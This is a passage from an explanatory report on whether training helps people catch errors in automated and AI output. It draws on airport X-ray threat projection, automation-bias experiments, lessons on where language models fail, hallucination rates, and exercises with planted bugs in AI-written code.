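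The experiments also used far more planted targets than airports do, at 17% of displays in the first experiment and 25% in the others, compared with 1–4% of images at airports. If planted targets work by making threats seem common, they might help much less at airport rates, although real threats are so rare that even 1% is a large increase. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. A second reviewer may therefore be the better use of the money, though this result doesn't show that planted cases are useless.

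### Fake threats that look fake

A screener who can recognise a projection as a fake may score well without being good at finding real threats. In Riz à Porta and colleagues' study, 51 professional screeners rated a sample of 600 projected images from one European airport. They judged that the system had misplaced or misaligned the threat in 24% of the images, for example by making it appear to pass through the heel of a shoe or lie at 45 degrees in a neatly packed bag. They also judged that 26% showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. They found at least one of these problems in 34% of the images.

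These figures probably overstate how often screeners recognize a projection as fake at work. The raters knew that every image contained one, could press a button to outline it, and had just spent an hour learning about possible faults. Before looking for particular faults, they said only 14% of the images looked artificial overall. Faults and unrealistic scenarios were also concentrated in images of loose items in trays, affecting 65% of them, compared with 8% of images of bags and suitcases.

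Buser tested whether TIP scores predict performance with real objects by comparing them with the results of covert tests at a European airport, in which people tried to carry actual threats through a checkpoint. Buser concluded that TIP can be a valid measure if each screener's score is based on enough projections. It takes about 100 projections to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that roughly 70% of the variation in scores reflects lasting differences between screeners and the rest is noise. At the usual rates, a screener has to check between 2,500 and 10,000 bags to see that many. With only 20 projections, the standard formula for test length gives a reliability of about 0.32, which is a poor basis for sending someone to remedial training.

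Screeners can also raise their TIP scores by flagging more bags, so an airport needs to look at how many harmless bags each screener stops.

Even so, a continuous record is useful for questions a one-off test can't answer. European rules limit continuous screening to 20 minutes, on the assumption that performance declines after that. In a four-month field study, Buser's team let screeners work for up to an hour and found that the hit rate fell over time only when screeners were analysing many images per minute. Buser suggests considering sessions of 30 to 40 minutes.

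### Training away from the checkpoint

Screeners also practise with stored images on computers, and European rules require at least six hours of such training and testing every six months. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2019) summarises a four-year study of 5,717 screeners by Halbherr, Schwaninger and colleagues (2013). Detection improved rapidly up to about 50 hours of training and more slowly after that. The relationship was logarithmic, so each doubling of training time, such as from 25 to 50 hours or from 50 to 100, improved detection by about the same amount.

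In their own experiment, Chavaillaz and colleagues compared certified screeners with students on X-rays of bags, half of which contained a gun or a knife. Among the 30 people who worked without automated help, screeners had a d′ of 2.29 and students 1.15. Screeners correctly marked the position of 74% of the threats, and students 42%. The whole gap can't be attributed to training, because airports select screeners as well as train them. But students already know what guns and knives look like, so the gap might have been wider for explosives.

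Training usually concentrates on what threats look like, but screeners spend nearly all their time looking at harmless objects. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training* (Muhl-Richardson, Parker and colleagues, 2021) tested whether novices could benefit from learning to recognise harmless objects instead. Sixty people sorted 196 X-ray images of single objects into categories, with feedback after each one. One group saw only threats, another saw only safe items such as phones and clothing, and the third saw an equal mix. All then judged 168 bags, half of which contained a threat that nobody had seen in training.

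| Training | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats only | 0.74 | 0.38 | 1.00 | −0.18 |
| Safe items only | 0.62 | 0.15 | 1.46 | +0.42 |
| Both | 0.70 | 0.19 | 1.45 | +0.19 |

People who studied only threats caught the most threats but were the worst at telling dangerous bags from safe ones. They had become more inclined to flag items, like the people who took the course on synthetic faces. People who studied only safe items were better at telling the two kinds of bag apart, but they missed 38% of the threats, too many for an airport to use that training alone. Mixed training looks like the best of the three. If these rates held for 1,000 bags, 50 of them dangerous, the mixed group would catch 35 threats and stop about 180 harmless bags, while the group that studied only threats would catch 37 and stop 361.

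The experiment had no untrained group, so it compares kinds of training but doesn't show how much any of them helped. Some safe items appeared in both training and the test, but Muhl-Richardson and colleagues found no sign that this explained the advantage.

The benefit looked smaller in a later experiment with harder bags. One group of 16 people received a longer version of the mixed training over two days, while another 16 spent the same time practising on whole bags with feedback. The trained group's d′ was 1.62, against 1.37 for the practice group, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.07). In ordinary bags, the trained group caught 81% of threats and the practice group 74%. In bags with many overlapping objects, they caught only 44% and 41%. Learning to recognise objects one at a time evidently doesn't prepare people very well for seeing them overlap.

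Bonuses for accuracy did not help either. In another of the experiments, people who could earn up to £4 extra had a d′ of 1.03, compared with 0.98 for people on a fixed payment. Bonuses did help with the logic puzzles, but those required no special knowledge.

### Planting errors in AI-written work

An organisation could copy TIP's basic method fairly easily. At the charity, someone could take a checked summary, change a rent rise of 4.1% to 14%, and put it among the summaries that staff review that week. Once a reviewer had accepted or corrected it, a message would show the altered figure and the source passage. Over time, the charity would have a record of how many planted errors each person catches. Teachers who plant bugs in student code, and companies that hide test items among rating tasks, use the same idea. Unlike a projected gun, a planted figure could do harm by ending up in a funding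 application, unless the system removes it after the review.

Someone who reviews 20 summaries a week, one of them with a planted error, would need nearly two years to record the 100 cases that airports need for a reliable score. The charity could plant more errors, or pool the results and measure the team instead of each person.

Planted errors might also look planted, just as a gun added to an X-ray image can appear to pass through a shoe. If the original summary called the 4.1% rise "modest", changing only the number would leave the phrase "a modest 14%". Staff could learn to notice clumsy edits like this, and their scores would then be a poor measure of how well they find mistakes that an AI system made itself.

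The biggest difference is in what reviewers are looking for. Guns and knives keep roughly the same shapes from year to year, although airports prohibit many other items and threats change. AI systems can make almost any kind of mistake, and the kinds may change with each new model. If the results with Ts and Os carry over, planting wrong percentages would make staff better at checking percentages but no better at noticing that a summary left out the report's main finding. Planting a wide variety of errors would be safer, but each kind would appear less often, and in Becker and colleagues' experiments rarely planted targets brought smaller gains.

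A gun is also visible in the X-ray, even when partly covered, whereas a reviewer can't tell that a rent figure is wrong without opening the report. Planted errors might prompt staff to open the report more often by making errors seem common, but the baggage experiments did not test this. The experiments are even less informative about errors that only an expert could recognise. The message shown after a planted error would explain that mistake, but it would not give a novice the knowledge to recognise the next one.

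The low-prevalence effect probably applies to AI output too, at least where errors are uncommon. In the AI feedback on the statistics exam, 7% of items contained an error, a little below the 10% in Becker and colleagues' first experiment. People who practice on material with a realistic share of errors, and get feedback on every item, may therefore learn that errors are rare and become less willing to flag anything. Practicing on material with many errors may make them more willing, as the phishing training did.

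Teaching people what sound work looks like is harder to copy from baggage screening, because nobody can recognise a true sentence by its appearance, as a screener can a hairdryer. The nearest equivalent might be to teach staff which odd-looking features of AI summaries are harmless, such as rounded figures or reordered points, so that they spend their time on the claims that need checking.

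## Does seeing a system fail teach people to check it?

Planted errors mainly teach people what mistakes look like. Trainers can also try to change how much people rely on a system. They can let people experience its failures during training, hoping they will check its work afterwards, or tell them where it tends to fail, so they know when to check. Most of the evidence on experiencing failures comes from simulated process control, in which a person supervises largely automated machinery. A few small trials with AI output have tested telling people where a system fails.

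### Living through a failure

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) asked 24 engineering students to supervise the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft. The system kept the air breathable by itself, but occasionally a valve leaked or a sensor broke. An automated aid then raised an alarm, named the fault and recommended a repair. Students could check the aid by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs. They had already spent four hours learning to find faults without it.

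The researchers warned all the students that the aid might fail and told them to cross-check it. For half of them, the aid then worked perfectly throughout training. For the others, it stayed silent during two of the ten training faults, and an experimenter made sure through feedback that they knew about both failures.

In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid handled the first nine faults correctly and stayed silent during the tenth. Among the students who had only been warned, 80% failed to notice the tenth fault before conditions became extreme, compared with 18.2% of those who had experienced silent faults in training. After one student was excluded for ignoring instructions, these percentages seem to represent eight of ten students and two of eleven. With groups this small, the size of the effect is uncertain, but chance would rarely produce such a gap (p < 0.01).

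When the aid stayed silent again during the thirteenth fault, 22.2% of the warned-only group missed it, compared with 18.2% of the others. The warned-only group had apparently learned from one silent fault during the test what the others had learned in training. The training therefore helped by letting people make their first mistake during practice. The manager of the small charity would probably start checking figures after a wrong one ruined a funding application, but it would be better to learn to check them beforehand.

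On the fourteenth fault, the aid raised the alarm but gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students carried out the wrong repair. Those who had met silent faults in training did no better than the rest. They had looked at the instruments more often when nothing seemed wrong (19 times a minute, against 14), but they checked the aid's diagnoses no more thoroughly. On average, students in both groups looked at about 60% of the readings they needed to check a diagnosis.

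Manzey, Bahner and Hueper found the reverse in 2006, according to Bahner and colleagues. Their aid gave wrong diagnoses during training, and students who saw these errors later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only been warned. But they did not look at the instruments any more often when the aid reported no fault. In both experiments, students learned to distrust the function that had failed but kept trusting the other.

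An AI-written summary can also fail in both ways, by giving a wrong figure or leaving out a finding. If these results carry over to summaries, a manager who has been misled by one kind of error won't start checking for the other. Bahner and colleagues advise trainers to include failures of every function. That is easier with an aid that has two functions than with a chatbot that writes summaries, code and lesson plans.

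### How well the checking holds up

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, used a newer version of the simulation to see whether people relax again once the aid has worked well for a while. They divided 88 engineering students into four groups. The aid gave half of the students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. It then gave every student either five or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one.

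Nine of the 44 students (20.4%) who had not already seen a wrong diagnosis accepted the final, wrong one, compared with two of the 44 (4.5%) who had. Only 11 students made the error, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger. This is still better evidence than the 2006 result because it shows fewer wrong decisions as well as more checking.

Students who saw the aid fail early kept checking it more thoroughly even after they trusted it again. The failure sharply reduced their trust, which took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. But throughout the two hours, they looked at an average of 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% for students who had seen no failure. The extra checking added no detectable time.

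Neither experiment reports how often students rejected a correct diagnosis, so we can't separate their ability to spot wrong diagnoses from a general tendency to reject diagnoses. This matters less than it did with the synthetic faces, because a student who doubted a diagnosis could find out whether it was right by looking at the instruments.

Knowing how to check may matter at least as much as having seen a failure, which gives people a reason to check but doesn't teach them how. In the 2010 experiment, even the students with no experience of failure accepted the wrong diagnosis only 20.4% of the time, compared with 74% in 2008. This may be because Reichenbach and colleagues admitted only students who had passed a test of finding faults by hand, though the experiments differed in other ways too.

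Even thorough checking sometimes failed. Of the 11 students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading they needed to reject it. Four of the five couldn't correctly report what they had just seen. Three, for example, said the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much lower than normal. Reichenbach and colleagues call this a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect. Similarly, someone could open the housing report at the right table, glance at the 4.1% and still approve the 14%. A record of which pages a reviewer opened would therefore be poor evidence of a good review.

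### Can training prevent automation bias?

Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". This seems to contradict the experiments above, even though Manzey worked on all of them.

The conclusion holds if "prevented" means "eliminated", because some students who had met silent faults in training still missed the ones in the test, and others followed a wrong diagnosis even after seeing one earlier. It would be wrong if it meant that training doesn't reduce the errors, since the fall from 80% to 18.2% is large, even though it applied only to the kind of failure that students had met.

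The review seems more accurate about instructions. Every student in both experiments had heard a warning to cross-check the aid, yet most of the 2008 group that received only the warning missed the first silent fault. The warning may still have helped, since neither experiment had an unwarned group for comparison. Whether written warnings and AI literacy courses work better is a separate question.

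Parasuraman and Manzey attribute much of the problem to attention. They found that people monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention. In the simulation, students also had to record a reading every minute and click on a symbol whenever it appeared. Someone who approves AI summaries between phone calls is in a similar position and might gain more from an uninterrupted half hour than from another training session.

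### What people learn from watching generative AI fail

Spacecraft alarms are very different from chatbots, but one recent experiment used a generative AI tool. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 American adults watch the tool make ten attempts to draw a diagram from written instructions. The tool failed one, three or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use it themselves, with a reward of $0.50 if it drew the right diagram.

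People who had seen more failures bid slightly less. The average bid was $0.27 after one failure, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the same rate, and who wanted only to maximise their expected winnings, would have bid about $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so they may have had reason to expect a different success rate. Even so, bids fell little given that some participants had seen five times as many failures as others.

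It made no significant difference whether the failures were on simple or complex diagrams. Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on easy tasks to put people off more, because such failures make a tool seem unpredictable. Bids measure willingness to use a tool, so this experiment doesn't show whether people who saw more failures would check its work more carefully. It does suggest that ten examples change people's general opinion of a tool only modestly. A trainer who has studied many more examples may be able to tell people things they wouldn't work out for themselves.

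### Telling people where a system fails

*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) is the main attempt to teach people how a system fails. Its method has four steps: find patterns in the system's failures, describe the patterns in words, teach them to people, and test whether people then do better.

To find the patterns, a program converts each question or image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar items have similar numbers. It then looks for clusters of similar items where people accept AI answers they would do better to ignore, or ignore answers they should accept. The lessons therefore cover the AI's strengths as well as its weaknesses.

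A language model then describes each cluster. Its first description is often too vague, so the program looks for counterexamples, such as an item that fits the description but lies outside the cluster, and has the model revise it. The model first described one cluster of road images as highways at night in any weather. After the program found a busy city street that resembled this description, the model eventually added that the highway was uncongested.

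The teaching starts with a card of basic facts about the AI, including its average accuracy. In each lesson, the learner tries an example while seeing the AI's answer, then finds out whether they and the AI were right. Next, they see a description of the example's cluster, more examples from it, and advice to use or ignore the AI on items of that kind. At the end, they repeat the lessons they got wrong.

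Mozannar and colleagues tested the method on two tasks, with about 50 people in each group. In one, participants judged whether a blurred road image contained a traffic light. People who used the AI without lessons were right 77.2% of the time, slightly less often than people or the AI alone. People who had taken the lessons were right 82.6% of the time, a difference that would be unlikely by chance alone (p = 0.04).

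Another group worked through examples and found out whether they and the AI were right, but saw no description of the pattern. This is close to just seeing the system fail. The group scored 80.4%, which was neither reliably better than the group with no lessons nor reliably worse than the group with full lessons. Its examples also came from clusters found by a different program, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the descriptions added.

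The other task was closer to checking a chatbot's work. People answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects, and were shown an answer and a one-sentence explanation from GPT-3.5. The lessons made no difference here. People scored 75.0% without them and 74.4% with them.

Mozannar and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that GPT-3.5 was much better than the participants, scoring 72.9% while they scored 52.8% on their own. The second is that its explanations often expressed uncertainty, so people already had some idea of when to doubt it. All the participants, including those without lessons, had also seen the card of basic facts.

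### Which failures are worth teaching?

Another possibility is that the lessons were poor. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) re-examined the method to find where it had gone wrong. They first proposed two measures of whether a failure pattern is worth teaching.

Coverage is the share of the system's errors that fit the pattern. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers that fit the pattern divided by the number of right answers that fit it.

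Suppose an AI system gives 1,000 answers, and 100 are wrong. Forty of the answers involve adding fractions, and 20 of those are wrong. The coverage is 20 ÷ 100, or 0.2, and the error ratio is 20 ÷ 20, or 1. The table compares this pattern with a much broader one and a much narrower one.

| Pattern | Answers that fit | Wrong | Right | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a number | 600 | 80 | 520 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
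| Adds fractions | 40 | 20 | 20 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Adds fractions of a mile | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.03 | 3.00 |

The broad pattern covers most of the errors but is hardly worth teaching, because its error ratio of 0.15 is not much higher than the ratio for all 1,000 answers (100 ÷ 900, or 0.11). The answers that fit the narrow pattern are usually wrong, but there are so few of them that a learner might never see one.

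These measures correspond to the scores used for reviewers. A reviewer who flagged every answer involving fractions and no others would have a hit rate of 20%, the same as the coverage, and a false-alarm rate of 20 out of 900, or 2.2%. So a reviewer who applies a good lesson perfectly may still have to find most errors by other means.

Stringham and colleagues treated a pattern as teachable if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning the system gets at least one in three such items wrong. They add that the threshold should depend on the stakes, and a doctor might want to know about patterns with a much lower error rate. GPT-3.5 had teachable patterns on MMLU in all the maths subjects and in two health subjects that together accounted for 36.7% of the errors in health.

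The description step looked weaker. Stringham and colleagues had a language model rate how well the automatic descriptions matched known failure patterns, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). Mozannar and colleagues' method never averaged more than 3.25 for any model tested. Giving GPT-4o all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common did better on most of the tests, and averaged as much as 4.47. For questions on abstract algebra, GPT-4o's description mentioned field extensions and cyclic groups, whereas the older method's referred to "complex mathematical problem-solving and logical reasoning", which is too vague to be of much use to a learner.

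### Why better predictions may not produce better answers

Stringham and colleagues also suspected that the earlier test measured the wrong thing. They reused its questions and descriptions, but asked people only whether they would use the AI for each question. Twenty people, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends, judged 20 questions, studied the descriptions and then judged the same questions again. Eighteen became better at predicting when the AI would fail, and the average improvement was large (0.88 standard deviations).

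This is encouraging, but the study had no control group, so some people might have improved just by thinking about the same questions twice. Part of the gain may also come from learning how the test worked. Five of the questions fitted none of the descriptions, and on these people were scored on whether they recognised that no description applied. Accuracy on them rose from 0 to 63%, but people could hardly have been expected to recognise this before they had seen any descriptions.

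Predictions became less accurate in four subjects, apparently because people applied the lessons too widely. After learning from one description that the AI did well on sociology, people seem to have assumed that it also did well on moral scenarios, and their accuracy there fell from 64% to 12%. On machine-learning questions, it fell from 50% to 8%. In the spacecraft simulation, by contrast, what students learned about one kind of failure did not carry over to another.

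Even if the descriptions made people better at predicting the AI's failures, they didn't help people answer more questions correctly, partly because rejecting a wrong answer isn't the same as finding the right one. Participants in Mozannar and colleagues' study were right 52.8% of the time without help. On a pattern with an error ratio of 0.5, the AI is still right two times in three, so someone who learned that pattern and answered those questions alone would probably do worse than someone who trusted the AI. For someone with the participants' unaided accuracy, rejecting the AI's answers helps only when the error ratio is above about 0.9.

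In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants who saw suggestions from an AI model followed them 61% of the time when the model was wrong. Those who rejected a wrong suggestion gave the right answer only 28.9% of the time.

Predicting where a system will fail is more useful when the reviewer can check the answer instead of guessing. If the charity manager knows that a system often misreports percentages, they can look up each percentage in the housing report. If they know that it often misunderstands tax law, they can ask an accountant. Experiments that let people choose only between the AI's answer and their own unaided answer probably understate the value of such knowledge at work, though they may be about right for a novice with no source to check and nobody to ask.

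### How lessons go out of date

A lesson about where a system fails may not apply to a later version. Stringham and colleagues analysed answers to 4,900 school maths problems, sorted by the skill required. GPT-3.5 had five teachable failure patterns, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o, a later model, had only one, which accounted for 11.2% of its errors. These counts leave out one skill on which accuracy was zero. At least four of the five GPT-3.5 patterns would therefore not have counted as teachable for GPT-4o.

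The change also made it harder to teach people about GPT-4o's remaining errors. Almost nine in ten of them fell outside the one pattern that met the threshold. Sorting the problems differently might reveal a pattern in those errors, but as a model gets better, its errors may become too rare or too scattered for a short list of warnings to cover.

Both of those models are now old. More recent evidence concerns models' general tendency to guess instead of admitting ignorance. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, developed for the testing company Artificial Analysis. One of its measures, the hallucination rate, is how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it did not answer correctly.

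In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for the newer GPT-6 Astra. The lowest rate on the company's later results page is 4%, for the Carbon and Argon versions of Google's Gemini 4. The comparison with Gemini is not exact because Artificial Analysis removed some questions and added others in October, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 40 points.

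The difference is large for a reviewer. Suppose two models each know the answers to 700 of 1,000 questions. A model with a hallucination rate of 50% will give wrong answers to 150 of the other 300, so about 18% of its answers will be wrong. A model with a rate of 4% will give 12 wrong answers, or less than 2%. The warning "It makes things up when it doesn't know" would be useful for the first model but misleading for the second, even if both were on the market at the same time.

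Trainers may have very little time to update their lessons. *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol after seven days and that the hallucination rate fell from 60% to 54%. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra also had a successor by mid-November. Seven days is hardly long enough to collect a model's errors, describe them and teach them, although most lessons may still apply if the new version differs only slightly.

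People who have seen a system fail can also keep checking it after the checks stop being useful. The students who saw an early wrong diagnosis kept checking nearly everything through 20 correct ones, which helped them because the aid failed again. If a more reliable aid had replaced it, much of that checking would have been unnecessary. The habit is probably still worth keeping when a check takes only a few seconds, as with a figure in an open report, because the reviewer doesn't know what the next model will get wrong.

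## Can novice programmers learn to review AI-generated code?

Someone who knows how to test a program can test code from any AI model, whereas a lesson about one model's weaknesses may not apply to the next. Code is also unusually easy to check. A reviewer can run it and compare the result with the right answer, and an automatic test can do this in a fraction of a second. Trainers can have a computer plant a fault in a working program and then run the tests to confirm that the program no longer works. Novices should therefore be able to learn to catch AI errors in code if they can learn to do so in any kind of work.

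### What a passing test proves

A unit test runs one small part of a program, usually a single function, on a chosen input and compares the output with the correct answer. A test of a sorting function might give it the list 2, 1 and check that it returns 1, 2. If the function passes, the reviewer knows that it works on that list, but it may still fail on others.

The following steps sort a list of n numbers, where i and j are positions in the list:

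```
for i from 1 to n − 1
    for j from i + 1 to n
        if item i > item j, swap them
```

For each position i, the function compares the number there with each later number and swaps the two if the later one is smaller. Suppose the inner loop, over j, starts at position 1 instead of i + 1.

On the list 2, 1, the only value of i is 1. The function compares the first number with itself, which changes nothing, and then with the second. Since 2 is greater than 1, it swaps them and returns 1, 2, so the faulty function passes the test.

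The list 1, 2, 3 exposes the fault. Nothing moves while i is 1, because the first number is already the smallest. When i is 2, the function compares the second number with the first. Since 2 is greater than 1, it swaps them, and the list becomes 2, 1, 3. The remaining comparisons change nothing, so the sorted list ends up out of order. A reviewer would find this fault by testing any list of three different numbers, but not by testing lists of two.

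A similar change can be harmless. If the inner loop started at i, one place too early, the function would compare each number with itself and then continue normally. A system that plants faults automatically therefore has to run the altered code to check that it fails.

A reviewer who sees the output 2, 1, 3 and knows that the function is wrong has detected a fault. Locating the fault means finding the line that causes it, and repairing it means changing the code so that the function works. Someone who asks a chatbot to rewrite the whole function may repair the fault without locating it. Someone who is good at locating faults may still approve a bad program because its tests passed and they didn't look for any. In most of the exercises that researchers have tried with students, somebody else has already detected the fault.

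### Beginners often can't read the code

Zi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, measured how well beginners without special training understand AI-written code. They asked 32 students who had taken one programming course to predict the output of short functions written by Code Llama, an older code-writing model. Half of the functions were faulty. For example, one should have reversed each word in a list and then sorted the list, but it reversed the words again at the end.

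Students correctly predicted all three outputs of a function in only 32.5% of the tasks, and they did worse when the function was faulty. Although the researchers had reminded them that the code might contain bugs, 29 of the 32 students at least once gave the output they expected from the task description instead of the code's actual output.

Zi and colleagues interpret this as automation bias. Some of it may have a simpler cause, because 18 students said the code used Python features they didn't know. If you can't work out what a function does, it's sensible to guess that it does what it should. Half the students also reported cases where they thought the code was wrong but couldn't predict its output. Warning such students to be careful probably wouldn't help much, since many of them need to learn more Python first.

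### Repairing planted faults

Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, made repairing AI-written code part of a take-home lab in an introductory course on the programming language C. Students described each task in words to a chatbot based on GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the code. The system then processed the code before students saw it:

1. It ran the code against a set of hidden tests.
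2. If the code failed, the student received it unchanged. Pădurean and colleagues call this a natural bug.
3. If the code passed, the same model wrote five new versions, each meant to contain a realistic fault.
4. The system ran these versions and gave the student the first one that compiled (so that it could run) but failed the tests.
5. If no version qualified, the student received the correct code.

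The planted faults were small. One made a function count every negative number twice, and another was the sorting fault described above. Students could edit the code themselves or send the chatbot a new request. A new request that produced correct code usually led to another planted fault, so students generally had to edit the code at some point to finish.

The data cover 917 students and 2,636 sessions, where a session is one student's work on one task. Students had faulty code to deal with in 6,071 turns. The table shows what students did on the first turn of a session.

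| | Planted fault | Natural fault |
|---|---|---|
| Edited the code first | 67.6% | 45.4% |
| Sent a new request first | 31.5% | 51.7% |
| Succeeded after editing | 92.2% | 63.3% |
| Succeeded after a new request | 87.7% | 43.3% |
| Median size of edit (characters) | 4 | 24 |

Students who edited code with a planted fault nearly always got it to work, though some needed several attempts. The 87.7% success rate for new requests is much weaker evidence of their ability. Pădurean and colleagues counted a request as successful if the chatbot's next program would have passed the tests before the system tampered with it. The chatbot had already written one correct program for these students, so it would probably write another whether or not they had understood the fault.

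The comparison between planted and natural faults is also uneven. The system could plant a fault only when a student's request had produced correct code, so planted faults went to students who had already described the task well. Many natural faults apparently began with a poor description. In a sample of requests students sent after a natural fault on the first turn, 31% corrected details such as the function's inputs and 28% added to the description of the task. Practice on planted faults doesn't teach students to notice that they have asked for the wrong thing.

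It also gives students little practice in detecting faults. The lab instructions warned them that the chatbot was likely to make mistakes, and the system showed them which tests had failed. More than nine in ten of the programs they received were faulty, so a student who assumed that every program was broken would nearly always have been right. In threat image projection, by contrast, the fake threats are scattered among mostly harmless bags. The 92.2% is therefore a repair rate and can't be used as a hit rate. There was also too little correct code to measure false alarms.

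The study can't show whether students learned anything either, because it had no control group and didn't test students later without help. In a questionnaire after the lab, many students said they had practised understanding and debugging code, and about half agreed that the faults were easy to find and fix. Pădurean and colleagues suggest giving planted faults to only some students, then testing all of them on new problems.

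### Finding an input that exposes the fault

A harder exercise asks students to write the failing test themselves. In *BugSpotter*, Pădurean, Denny and Singla (2025) gave 741 students in an introductory C course three function descriptions, each with a faulty program. For each one, students had to write an input that exposed the fault, the wrong output it would produce, and the correct output. One function was supposed to add up the positive numbers in a list but added up the negative ones. For the list 1, −2, 3, it returned −2 instead of 4.

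When a language model had written the faults, students succeeded 67.2% of the time on this problem and about 40% of the time on the other two. They did about as well when an instructor had written the faults. One of the harder problems called for a function that calculates average rainfall, and one faulty version didn't handle the case where there are no valid measurements. Testing it with rainfall of 1, 2 and 3 would give the correct average, so that test wouldn't expose the fault.

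These students knew that every program was faulty, yet on two of the three problems most of them couldn't produce a test case that showed the fault. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, students who were given a failing test repaired over 90% of the planted faults they chose to edit. The tasks were different, and *BugSpotter* was stricter because it also required the exact wrong output. Still, the gap suggests that finding an input that reveals a fault is harder than repairing the fault. Checking the wrong thing was also the most common reason that the programmers with coding agents missed errors.

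People who can't read code can still do part of a review. An accountant with an AI-written program for adding up expenses could run it on last year's receipts, whose total they already know, and then add a refund to see whether the total falls. They would use their knowledge of accounts to choose these tests. If either test failed, they might not be able to find the fault, but they would know not to use the program.

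In *How to Teach Programming in the AI Era?*, Ma, Shen and colleagues (2023) tested whether practice improves these skills. In their system, HypoCompass, students practise detecting and explaining faults by playing a teaching assistant who helps simulated classmates with faulty programs. They first write a set of tests for the problem. For each faulty program, they pick a test that exposes the fault and choose an explanation from a list. If the explanation is right, a language model repairs the code. If it is wrong, the classmate sends a confused reply pointing out how the program's behaviour conflicts with the explanation.

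Nineteen students with limited programming experience took a test, practised on six faulty programs and took a second test, all in about an hour. On the second test, their scores were 11.7% higher (apparently percentage points) and they finished 13.6% faster. Scores rose by 15.8% on questions about explaining a fault, but only by 6.1% on questions about choosing good tests. Students had scored lower on the explanation questions in the first test, so they had more room to improve.

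People wrote the faults in both tests, while a language model wrote those in the practice programs, so the gain did not come just from remembering particular bugs. But the study had no control group, so familiarity with the test could account for much of the improvement.

HypoCompass shows that exercises with planted faults can be produced quickly. A person needed about 15 minutes to check and correct a full set of generated exercises, while experienced teaching assistants took about an hour to write a set. However, both HypoCompass and *BugSpotter* asked the language model for mistakes that students typically make. Current models usually get the small functions in these exercises right, so reviewers at work are more likely to see something like the program that ignored refunds than a loop that starts in the wrong place.

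### Teaching a method for locating faults

Practice may work better when someone teaches students how to search for faults. Zhang, Roy and Arnaoudova (2025), in *Context-Specific Instruction*, ran a controlled experiment with 44 computer science students. The researchers took programs from the code-sharing site GitHub and planted one fault in each. Students had to name the faulty line without changing the program. This task was close to reviewing AI code, but the programs were not AI-generated.

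In each session, students practised on one program, learned where its fault was and then took a test on another program. One group had no instructions during practice. Another had general advice, such as getting an overview of the code, and a third had detailed steps. The fourth had the same steps filled in for the practice program, including where it started and which parts called which others. No group had instructions during the test.

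After one session, the group with filled-in steps located the fault 80% of the time, while the other groups did so 20% to 44% of the time. It also scored 80% in a final session after a three-week break. The group without instructions had practised and then seen the answer, as in most planted-error training. One session of this apparently taught students much less than being walked through a real program.

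The groups had only 11 students each, so one student's answer could change a group's score by about nine points. The students had been programming for four years on average, though most were fairly new to C#, the language used in the experiment. A complete beginner might need much longer.

Zhang and colleagues told students that each program contained exactly one fault, in one statement. A reviewer at work doesn't know how many faults there are, if any, and has to decide when to stop looking. The experiment therefore shows that instruction can help people locate a fault they know exists, but not that they would have suspected it without being told.

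Other research suggests that people can learn to debug. *Debugging in Computational Thinking*, a meta-analysis of 62 results from 18 articles, found an average effect of 0.64, which is fairly large for teaching. Systematic instruction was among the most effective approaches. However, the results varied so much that the true effect of a particular course could be anywhere from −0.54 to 1.82, which means some courses may make students worse at debugging.

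### Noticing a fault that nobody has mentioned

Researchers have to plant faults secretly to find out whether students notice them unprompted. Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) did this in *To Tab or Not to Tab* with Clover, a tool that suggests the next line of code as a student types. Clover occasionally suggested a line that did the wrong thing, such as subtracting one from a counter that should have gone up. The 55 students were in their second programming course and didn't know about these checks. They failed a check if they accepted the bad line.

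Students who accepted more suggestions by pressing Tab tended to fail more checks (a correlation of 0.73, where 1 is the maximum). Part of this correlation is built into the measure, because a student who accepts everything also accepts the bad lines. Comparing how often each student accepted good and bad lines would separate the ability to tell them apart (sensitivity) from a general tendency to accept suggestions (response bias).

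Failing checks was only weakly associated with doing badly on the programming task (a correlation of −0.17). Students could run tests as they worked, so they could fix a bad line before they finished. Hutchison and colleagues did not train anyone, but a trial could use hidden checks like these before and after a course. That would be a much better test of whether students notice errors than another exercise in which they already know the code is broken.

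### When there is no reliable test

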